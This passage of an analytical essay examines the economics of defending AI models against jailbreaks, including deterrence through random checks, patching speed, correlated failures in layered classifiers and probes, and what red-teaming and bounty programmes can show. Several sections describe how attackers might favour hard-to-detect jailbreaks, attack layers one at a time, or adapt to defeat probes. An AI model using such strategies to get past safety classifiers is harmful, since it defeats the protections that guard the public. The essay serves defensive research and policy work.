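This is negative once *q* is above 25%. A company can therefore deter the attacker for 26 cents per conversation by announcing that it will check 26% of conversations, provided the attacker believes it.

When both sides move at the same time, neither can commit, so each has to guess what the other will do. If attackers stayed away, the company would save money by not checking, and then the attackers would return. The only stable outcome is for the company to check 25% of conversations and for 1% of conversations to be attacks. Checking a conversation then costs $1, the same as the average cost of not checking it (1% × $100). Being able to commit therefore cuts the company's costs by about three-quarters.

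Random checks work here because an attacker who is caught loses something. If the attacker loses nothing by failing, randomness helps the attacker instead. For example, if a classifier let through a random 10% of the requests it would otherwise block, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of getting one through within 22 attempts.

Secrecy goes further than randomness by hiding the policy as well. Hardt and colleagues say that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because details can leak and outsiders can often infer how a classifier works from its decisions. But they accept that some classifiers may not work well without secrecy.

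Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a partly secret safeguard. The system card said the model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, but users would not be told when this was happening. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible, so users now see when a flagged request goes to a weaker model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one, the company said, could be narrower and cause very few false positives.

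This argument has some merit. An attacker who can't tell whether a request was blocked learns less from each query, so the company needs a smaller margin. But the attacker could still compare the answers with another model's. Harmless users are worse off, because if they don't know that an answer was deliberately weakened, they have no reason to reword the question or try another model. They also can't report the false positive, and the company needs those reports to improve the classifier.

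Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards are a compromise between secrecy and openness. The company publishes a list of what its classifiers are meant to block, but warns that this may change. The list tells legitimate users roughly what to expect, but it is less useful to attackers, who are looking for places where the classifier behaves differently from the list.

### Which side leads when both adapt

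Most work on strategic classification assumes that the defender leads and everyone else responds immediately. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that which side leads depends on how fast each adapts. They call a defender proactive if it updates its classifier more slowly than people adapt to it, and reactive if it updates faster.

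If a spam filter stays the same for months, a spammer does best to write whatever gets past it most often. But if the filter retrains every couple of hours and the spammer changes his messages only once a week, a message that beats the current filter will soon stop working. The spammer is then the leader and the filter the follower, so he does better to choose the message that will succeed most often after the filter has reacted to it.

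Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-sharing drivers who did this deliberately. The drivers logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back on.

Under certain assumptions, the two sides settle at the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the side that adapts more slowly leads. A company can therefore choose to lead or follow by choosing how often it retrains. Zrnic and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, a standard kind of classifier, both sides prefer the outcome in which the defender follows. They studied people who want better scores from an institution that wants accurate predictions, so the result may not extend to jailbreaking.

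Faster patching changes which jailbreak is worth using. Suppose one jailbreak yields 100 useful answers an hour but the company notices it immediately, and another yields only five an hour but goes unnoticed for a week. If the company retrains every 30 days, the first can yield up to 72,000 answers and the second up to 3,600, so attackers will use the first. If the company patches within an hour of noticing a jailbreak, the first yields about 100 answers and the second about 840, so attackers will switch to the second.

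In this example, hourly patching cuts the harm about 85-fold. Patching even faster would prevent almost no further harm, but detecting the quiet jailbreak in half the time would halve the harm that remains. A company that patches quickly should therefore expect attackers to favour jailbreaks that are hard to detect, and should spend more on monitoring.

Real companies can be faster or slower than their attackers, depending on the attacker. Anthropic can retrain a classifier in under an hour but may need days to deploy it, and an hourly patch would have to skip most of the checks for false positives and for old attacks that work again. Expert teams have found universal jailbreaks within hours, so the company is slower than they are. It is forced into the role of leader and needs a boundary that will hold up for days while they study it. AISI's automated attack, by contrast, took months to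 develop. A company could retrain many times in that period, so anyone who spends months on a method has to look for one that will survive retraining.

Zrnic and colleagues' theorems assume that all the attackers adapt at about the same speed and that the company adapts at a very different speed. Neither is true here, so the theory is a rough guide at best. It suggests that a company that retrains slowly needs a wide margin, while one that retrains quickly can use a narrower one if it also detects attacks quickly. When a single answer could do great harm, no patch is fast enough, so the company has to rely on the margin. Anthropic's approach to biology fits this, since the company started with a very wide margin and narrowed it later.

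A company can also commit to how it will respond to jailbreaks. For the most severe ones, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor its reporting channels around the clock. If attackers believe this commitment, they have to consider how quickly the company will fix a jailbreak as well as the current classifier, as in Majumdar and Chavan's model of deterrence.

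### Pressure to loosen the filters

A commitment deters attackers only if they expect the company to keep it. In the example with random checks, the company could save 26 cents per conversation by quietly stopping the checks once the attackers had left. The temptation to abandon a wide safety margin is stronger, because customers complain about false positives but nobody sees the attacks that the margin prevented. Customers can also move to a competitor whose model refuses less.

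Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that responsible companies can counteract this by setting an example that others feel pressure to follow. Anthropic had always presented the broad version of its biology classifier as temporary, so narrowing it didn't break a promise, but it does give attackers reason to expect margins to shrink. The suspension of Fable 5 created pressure in the opposite direction.

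A company can avoid choosing where to put the boundary by not releasing the model to the public. This is the widest possible margin, and the most burdensome for harmless users, because it blocks every public request. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it decided that Claude Mythos was too good at hacking for general release.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back again and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it may extend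 the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Normally, a looser filter makes a model easier to sell. During the release pause, however, Anthropic can't sell a new frontier model to the general public until its filters are better, so commercial pressure favours improving them. But if the company alone decides when they are good enough, the same pressure could lead it to lower that standard. That would be harder if Anthropic fixed a test in advance, such as how many hours an outside team needs to find a universal jailbreak at a given rate of false positives.

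It is hard to tell how much the company is giving up. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that its stock market debut, less than two weeks earlier, raised a record $81 billion. Investors may have thought that the delays would cost little or would strengthen the company's reputation. If so, Anthropic has little reason to abandon them, but keeping to them is weak evidence that it would keep an expensive promise. A single day's share price is also hard to interpret, particularly as Nolan mentions rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

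Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the company sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. In his essay, Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days, a weaker voluntary measure than the rule he wants for everyone.

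A law would make such commitments more credible. Amodei wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Anthropic couldn't drop a legal requirement when it became inconvenient, and it would lose fewer customers by complying because its competitors would have to comply too. For now the pause is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it whenever it decides its filters are good enough.

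## Whether layers multiply the difficulty

A company can avoid relying on a single boundary by putting several safeguards around the same model:

- refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests
- classifiers that read the prompt, the answer or both
- probes that read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it writes)
- access controls, such as identity checks and account bans
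- offline monitoring, which examines stored conversations later

Engineers call layered safeguards defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI include it in their published safety approaches. If an attacker has to beat every layer at once, several imperfect safeguards might together be very strong, and a company wouldn't have to patch any single classifier to perfection.

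### What a shared weakness costs

If three layers each miss one attack in 100 and their failures are independent, all three miss the same attack with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) gives a mathematical reason for optimism: the number of layers a defender needs grows more slowly than the number of attackers. In this example, a fourth such layer, also independent, would offset a hundredfold increase in attackers.

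But if the same attacks beat all three layers, the joint rate stays at one in 100, and two of the layers add nothing. Most real systems fall somewhere in between. Engineers in the nuclear and rail industries often describe this with a beta factor, the share of each component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components. If a tenth of failures share a cause, the joint rate is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001 + 0.0000007,

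or about one in a thousand. The shared cause accounts for more than 99.9% of that. A fourth layer with the same weakness would change almost nothing, and neither would repairing every failure that the layers don't share. Halving the shared cause would halve the joint rate.

Shared causes are common even when people try to avoid them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Language models also make similar mistakes, and according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), their errors overlap more when the models are more accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. Anthropic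 builds its larger jailbreak classifiers from its own Claude models, so they may well share some blind spots with the model they guard.

### Attackers choose the inputs

The beta factor treats the shared failures as a fixed share, but an attacker can seek them out. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a formula that makes this easier to see. Let θ_A(*x*) be the probability that layer A misses a particular attack *x*, and let *Q*_A be the average of θ_A over all the attacks that arrive. Then

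P(A and B both miss) = *Q*_A · *Q*_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones that B tends to miss.

Suppose nine attacks in ten are crude and each layer misses 0.1% of them, while the rest are skilled and each layer misses 9.1% of those. Each layer then misses 1% of attacks on average, so multiplying the averages predicts that both miss one attack in 10,000. The true figure is

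0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² ≈ 0.00083,

or about one in 1,200, even though the layers fail independently on any given attack. Someone who sends only skilled attacks gets past both layers about once in 120 attempts. The layers haven't changed, only the mix of attacks. A joint miss rate measured on last year's attacks can therefore be far too optimistic about an attacker who has studied the system.

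Layers also multiply the search effort only if the attacker can't work on them separately. A lock with three dials of 100 positions has a million combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief can set them one at a time and needs at most 300 tries. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini point out that guessing a separate password for each of *N* servers takes *N* times the effort of guessing one, but a flaw common to all of them lets an attacker into every server with almost no extra work.

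OscarD (2025) concludes in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that a capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so one very secure layer can be a better use of a limited budget. A commenter replied that safety engineers add layers because even a good barrier can fail, and that this was never an excuse for weak barriers. The reply is fair, but a company still has to decide whether to spend its next month adding a layer or repairing its best one.

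### Measurements of whole systems

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often layers miss the same harmful actions when they check what AI agents propose to do, such as deleting a database. The checks should have blocked 560 of the 1,119 proposed actions. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these 560. If their misses were independent, both judges would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. A set of text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and a judge both missed the same action only 1.3% of the time, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

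Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates).

By this formula, the two judges are worth about 1.3 layers, while the rules and the judge are worth about 2.1.

Yang also found that repairing one layer can leave the whole system no stronger. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% (on a stricter count that treats referrals to a human as misses). But when the rules worked alongside any three of the judges, the same dangerous actions got through as before, because the judges already caught every additional action that the new rules caught. A company that tests only the classifier it has just patched could mistake such a repair for progress. However, nobody in Yang's study adapted their attacks to the layers, and someone who knew the rules could write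 an action that none of them matched.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did use adaptive attacks, against seven safeguards around Vicuna, an old and fairly small open-weight model. One safeguard, a guard classifier, cut attack success from 74% to 3% on its own, and all seven together cut it only to 2%. A different kind of attack got past the guard classifier 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort, so even the layer that provided nearly all the protection was much weaker than it had first appeared.

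Without the guard classifier, the best of the other six safeguards let through 65% of attacks on its own, and the six together let through 57%. When tested separately, all six had failed on the same 47% of requests, so anyone combining those results would have predicted 47%. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against such estimates and attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance could explain much of it. By their correlation figure, two separate runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards would both succeed on only about 67% of requests, although each succeeds on 74%.

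The layers also refused more harmless requests together than separately. The unguarded model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts, and at least one safeguard refused 60 of them when tested alone, but the full set refused 83. Production classifiers have much lower false-positive rates, but the same problem applies whenever any single layer can block a request. A company with a fixed limit on false positives may have to loosen its existing layers each time it adds another, which offsets some of the added protection.

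*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), from FAR.AI and AISI, reports that an open-source defense pipeline cut the success rate of standard attacks to 0%, but that an attack designed for the pipeline succeeded 71% of the time.

### Cascades and ensembles

The final system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic contains a cascade and an ensemble, which have nearly opposite effects on an attacker.

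In the cascade, an attack that the probe clears never reaches the larger classifier, so the attacker needs to beat only one of the two. If each missed 1% of attacks independently, the cascade would miss about 2%, which is worse than either alone. The probe therefore has to escalate almost every attack, and in doing so it also escalates a lot of harmless traffic. The cascade's advantage is that it refuses fewer harmless requests, because a refusal requires both that the probe escalates the request and that the final score is too high. In practice, fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges end in a refusal.

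The ensemble decides what happens to the escalated exchanges. It combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the system blocked every exchange with a combined score above 0, it would block one that scored 2 on the probe and −1 on the classifier, because the combined score would be 0.65. The classifier alone would have let it through. Letting either layer block an exchange on its own would catch more attacks, but it would also block every harmless exchange that either layer wrongly flagged.

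Averaging works best when the two layers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with a smaller classifier's. Together, the probe and the larger classifier let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either did alone, while combining the two classifiers helped only modestly. They chose the weights on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, which slightly inflates it. More importantly, nobody had designed those attacks to beat the ensemble. In live red-teaming, the final system had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but attackers found too few to show that the ensemble was responsible.

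The reduction in computing is much clearer. If the old pair of input and output classifiers used 100 units of computing, a single exchange classifier used 150, a cascade of two exchange classifiers used 27.8, and the final system used 3.5. A more efficient version of the larger classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself, without layering. But the smaller classifier had used about 77% of the cascade's computing, and the probe that replaced it used almost none. A company could use some of the computing saved to run a stronger classifier on the exchanges that the probe escalates.

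Google DeepMind got a similar result with prompts about cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) combined a probe with a language model that judged only the prompts the probe was unsure about. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

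Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's answer more easily than its internal activations. That may be true of its own probes, but it doesn't hold for every probe. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a probe on one of Vicuna's middle layers blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but none once the attack had adapted to it.

### Making layers less alike

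A designer can do better than layers that fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini recommend "tailored diversity", in which each layer is strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common. Layer A misses 1.9% of one kind and 0.1% of the other, and layer B does the reverse. Each layer still misses 1% of attacks on average, but both miss the same attack only about once in 53,000 times, about five times less often than if they failed independently. The attacker also gains nothing by switching from one kind to the other.

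Giving layers different inputs is one way to achieve this. In Anthropic's first system, Sharma and colleagues intended the input classifier to catch attempts to evade the output classifier. When attackers got past both, Anthropic moved to an exchange classifier. But an exchange classifier also reads the prompt, so a disguise that gets past an input classifier might get past it too. *STACK* (2025), the paper on the FAR.AI and AISI pipeline, gives this as the reason for using output classifiers that never read the prompt. A company could run both kinds, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, but that would take more computing and probably produce more false positives.

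Different training data should also help. Anthropic trained its probe on the same exchanges as the classifiers, with labels from another classifier. The probe's errors still differed from theirs, presumably because it reads activations instead of text. But if those exchanges leave out some kind of attack, every layer trained on them could have the same gap. Patching may also make the layers more alike if they are all retrained on the same new jailbreaks. Training the layers on separately produced examples, or building one from another developer's model, would make shared gaps less likely.

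The company should also avoid revealing which layer refused a request. McKenzie and colleagues assumed that attackers could tell when they measured the 71% success rate, and some current systems still allow this. An attack developed on a different pipeline succeeded 33% of the time, but the lower figure can't be attributed to secrecy about the layers alone, because those attackers also had no access to the target to practise on. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making refusals identical in wording and timing, and keeping the models used as filters separate from those the public can download. Identical refusals are hard to arrange when users watch the answer appear word by word, because an answer that stops halfway shows that the prompt passed its checks.

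Finally, at least one layer should work across conversations, as batch-level monitoring does. Such a layer becomes more effective when the other layers reveal less. If the three dials of the lock were three classifiers, an attacker who could tell which one had refused would need about 300 attempts. With the 20-flag limit and $5 accounts from the earlier example, that would take 15 accounts and cost $75. An attacker who couldn't tell would have to beat all three at once, which would take about a million attempts and 50,000 accounts, and cost $250,000.

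## What red-teaming and bounties can show

Layers can share unexpected weaknesses, so a company can't tell how strong its whole system is by testing each layer separately. It has to pay people to attack the whole system and then decide what their results mean. A verified jailbreak proves that the system can be broken, but it is much harder to interpret a search that finds nothing.

### What a failed search rules out

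Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system in Cunningham and colleagues' tests without finding a universal jailbreak. Assume for now that each attempt had the same small chance *p* of producing one, independently of the others. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about e^(−*pn*). This drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* failures one can be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it gives

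3 / 198,000 ≈ 1.5 in 100,000.

At that rate, an attacker who made 660,000 attempts, as many as AISI's automated attack needed, would expect ten successes. To be 95% confident that such an attacker had at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, testers would have to make about 39 million attempts without a success.

The rule also applies to time. The testers spent 1,736 hours, so a universal jailbreak should take people like them at least 580 hours on average. Claude Fable 5's pre-launch public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours, which supports a lower bound of only 330 hours on the average.

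These limits are too optimistic because attempts aren't independent. People try an idea, change a few words and try again. If the 198,000 attempts were 200 ideas, each tried about 1,000 times, the success rate per idea could be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three. Someone with 46 new ideas could then have an even chance of success.

The number of attempts also depends on whom the researchers count. Cunningham and colleagues included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some people were using the free access for other purposes. This filter is sensible, but it could leave out an expert whose queries rarely triggered the classifier.

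The number of testers can matter more than the number of attempts. If only one person in 50 could ever break a system, a programme with 30 participants would have a 55% chance of including nobody who could, however long they all worked. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, all 183 active participants failed, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 1.6% among similar people. In the public challenge that followed, four of 339 participants (1.2%) got through every level. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the winners shared $55,000, and that two of them combined several jailbreaks instead of finding one that worked on every level.

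Real attackers may not resemble the testers. AISI's experts jailbroke Fable 5 within hours, although Anthropic didn't count the jailbreak as universal. New tools can also make an old result obsolete. UK AISI believes its automated attack was the first of its kind to beat Constitutional Classifiers, so earlier testers could not have ruled it out. A failed search is good evidence about people with similar skills and tools who give up after a similar amount of work, but weak evidence about a state with its own research team.

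### Estimating how many finds will be new

When testers do find jailbreaks, the duplicates are informative. If they keep reporting the same few, they have probably found most of what their methods can find. Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula, which grew out of their wartime codebreaking:

chance that the next find is new ≈ (number of jailbreaks reported exactly once) / (total number of reports).

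Suppose a company receives 40 reports. Ten each describe a jailbreak that nobody else reported, and the other 30 describe eight jailbreaks that several people found. The estimate is 10/40, so about a quarter of the next reports should describe new jailbreaks. This is because a report picked at random from the 40 describes a jailbreak missing from the other 39 only if it is one of the ten.

Patching interferes with this estimate. Once the company blocks a jailbreak, nobody can find it again, so almost every later report looks new. To avoid this, the company has to collect reports on one unchanged version before patching it, or test later finds on the old version. Paying only the first finder causes a similar problem, because people have little reason to report a jailbreak they think someone else has already reported.

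The company also has to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. If six of the ten one-off finds are variants of jailbreaks that other people reported, only four are left and the estimate falls to 10%. To predict how much work remains, it makes the most sense to count two jailbreaks as one if a single repair would block both.

The estimate applies only to the testers' next find, because it weights each undiscovered jailbreak by the chance that these testers will come across it. A jailbreak that makes up one in 10,000 of their finds hardly affects the estimate, but an attacker with a different tool might find it on the first day. The formula also leaves out how severe the next new jailbreak will be and how long it will take to find.

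### Unclaimed prizes

The largest prize in Cunningham and colleagues' tests was $35,000, which pays for 350 hours of work if testers value their time at $100 an hour. A skilled tester who expected to find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours would have had good reason to try, so an unclaimed prize suggests that skilled testers expected the search to cost more than $35,000. But the prize could go unclaimed whether a jailbreak costs $40,000 or $4 million to find. If a jailbreak is worth $1 million to a criminal group, the unclaimed prize is no evidence that the group will give up.

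Competition weakens even that conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. If ten equally good testers enter, each can expect at most $2,500, which pays for 25 hours at $100 an hour. The prize might then go unclaimed because nobody worked longer than that. But many testers work for enjoyment or reputation. At the same rate, the 1,736 hours testers spent on Anthropic's final system would have cost about $174,000, five times Anthropic's top prize.

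A company could better measure the cost of finding a jailbreak by raising the prize until someone claimed it. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes such a scheme for software flaws, in which the reward grows steadily and only the first reporter gets paid. But someone who finds a jailbreak may wait for a larger prize. If the prize starts at $25,000 and grows by $5,000 a month, and there is a 5% chance each month that someone else reports the same jailbreak, the finder gets the highest expected payout by waiting until the prize reaches $95,000. That takes 14 months, during which the jailbreak still works. For jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon, that delay seems too dangerous to justify the better measurement.

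### Many searchers or one long search

Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. By their formula, twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many software flaws. But each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme, and the expected payoff from continuing fell to about a third by the tenth flaw.

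Their explanation is that each person's skills and habits expose some flaws and not others, so more hours add little once a person has found what their own approach can reveal. In a simple version of this theory, each tester has a 2% chance of having an approach that works and needs 40 hours to find out. One tester working 4,000 hours still has a 2% chance of success, while 100 testers working 40 hours each have an 87% chance that at least one succeeds.

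Large products with many flaws probably attract more researchers, so the study doesn't prove that adding researchers causes more finds. Universal jailbreaks are also far rarer than software flaws. Still, Maillart and colleagues advise continually recruiting new people instead of working to retain the best performers. That advice suits jailbreaks well if different people find different ones.

Their data also show why a company shouldn't treat a fall in reports as proof that its defences are improving. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined, with the rate in week ten about 40% of the rate in week one. Some of that decline was due to researchers leaving. Each new programme that opened on the platform was associated with roughly one fewer report a month to each existing programme.

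Something similar may be happening to AI red-teaming. Gray Swan runs the Arena, a public platform where people compete to make AI models break their rules. When it opened in September 2024, skilled testers could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. In Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, chief executive Matt Fredrikson says that the tests now demand much more technical skill, and that fewer people are able and willing to do them. The Arena's community of about 15,000 hasn't shrunk, but he says it would have shrunk if the company hadn't worked hard to keep it going. Models have become more robust over the same period, so successful jailbreaks could become rarer both because models are harder to break and because fewer people are able and willing to test them.

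### Current programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI both invite outsiders to report jailbreaks, on very different terms:

| Programme | What testers look for | Top prize | Who can take part | Can they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology programme | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | No |
| Anthropic's weapons programme | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $35,000 in published tests | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent |
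| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme on HackerOne | Cyber jailbreaks | None | Anyone | Yes, once they agree the timing |

OpenAI's programme began as a series of short contests. In one, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. The GPT-5.5 contest offered the same top prize for only five questions. If a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently, it works on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. A win in the GPT-5.5 contest would therefore not show that the newer model was weaker.

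In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the $25,000 prize. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won before. The original prize may have attracted too few skilled people, or jailbreaks may have become harder to find. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they can't settle the question.

Anthropic opened its Fable 5 programme when the model returned in July 2026. It accepts reports of potential cyber jailbreaks but excludes tricks that merely reveal the model's standing instructions, which the company publishes anyway. For its weapons tests, Anthropic changed the terms to get better reports. In the last two rounds that Cunningham and colleagues describe, testers received old questions with the grading rubrics, which gave them an advantage over real attackers, who have no rubric. The company also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks,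 cut those for narrower ones and paid extra for more detailed answers.

The largest recent contest, Gray Swan's relaunched Arena, opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants try to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in web pages or other material the agents will read. The results will be useful to companies that build agents, but they provide little evidence of how well a jailbreak classifier stops a user who asks for something harmful.

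### Reporting, selling and publishing

Testers help the defender only when they report the jailbreaks they find. In Majumdar and Chavan's race, only reported flaws count towards the company's rate of discovery. In the earlier example, a company that repairs flaws in one day has to find each one within ten days to deter an attacker. If half of the testers keep quiet, each flaw takes 20 days on average to reach the company, which must then repair flaws in half a day to deter the same attacker. The coverage theorems' bound on the time to find every attack also doubles when testers report only half of the attacks they find.

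One reason not to report a flaw is that selling it may pay more. Suppose a finder thinks there is a 50% chance that a company will accept a report and pay $50,000. Reporting is then worth $25,000 on average, so a buyer who offers $30,000 will tempt a finder without scruples. The company could raise the prize above $60,000, or it could keep the prize at $50,000 and make acceptance more predictable, so that the finder expects a better than 60% chance of being paid. For this reason, Maillart and colleagues recommend making payment quicker and more certain.

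Skilled people also have other ways to earn money. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI now pays base rewards of up to $100,000 for exceptional flaws in its ordinary software, twice its prize for a universal biology jailbreak. But a critical flaw that isn't exceptional earns at most $30,000 before bonuses, so the jailbreak prize isn't low by comparison.

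Other people who find jailbreaks publish them. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release. According to Cyber Security News' *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Jailbroken to Generate Stack Exploits*, he argued that the safeguards create a false sense of security and frustrate legitimate researchers. When a jailbreak is posted publicly, attackers can learn about it at the same time as the company.

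In an August 2026 essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies push people towards publishing jailbreaks by making them so hard to report responsibly. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. They suggest that companies may fear lawsuits, because a record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence.

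Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the NDAs in existing programmes. Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without its permission, even after it has fixed them. If a jailbreak also works on other companies' models, it is unclear whether the finder may warn those companies. Some skilled people refuse these terms; one commenter on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme wrote that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". If the people who stay away are better than average, an unclaimed prize is even weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

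Secrecy is useful because a published jailbreak can do harm until the company blocks it. The period of secrecy could be fairly short, since a company that runs its own model can repair it for every user at once, whereas software makers have to wait for customers to install an update. But repairs often work less well against altered versions of an attack, and a full description could help someone create such a version. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal allows for this by having researchers keep prompts and harmful answers secret. Researchers could still describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay, and could tell governments and other affected companies in the meantime.

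Google, by contrast, has said that jailbreaks aren't suited to disclosure programmes because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that they could report a single bad answer but had no way to describe a method. They also argue that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues' results support this claim for attacks that resemble the examples. Google's description fits other cases better, such as the weaknesses that led Anthropic to redesign its classifiers. Even in those cases, a company has to know about the problem before it can begin the long-term work.

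Companies also grade the reports themselves, and they have a reason to play down a jailbreak that would embarrass them. Anthropic's draft severity scale partly addresses this problem for cyber jailbreaks. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, asks companies to publish how easily people can bypass their safeguards, how well the model performs when they do, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests.

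Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and pay the finders from a shared fund. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done much of this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the center. An organisation that received reports from every company could also count duplicates and publish how long each repair took. But it would need very good security, because it would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, and it could do little if companies ignored its messages.
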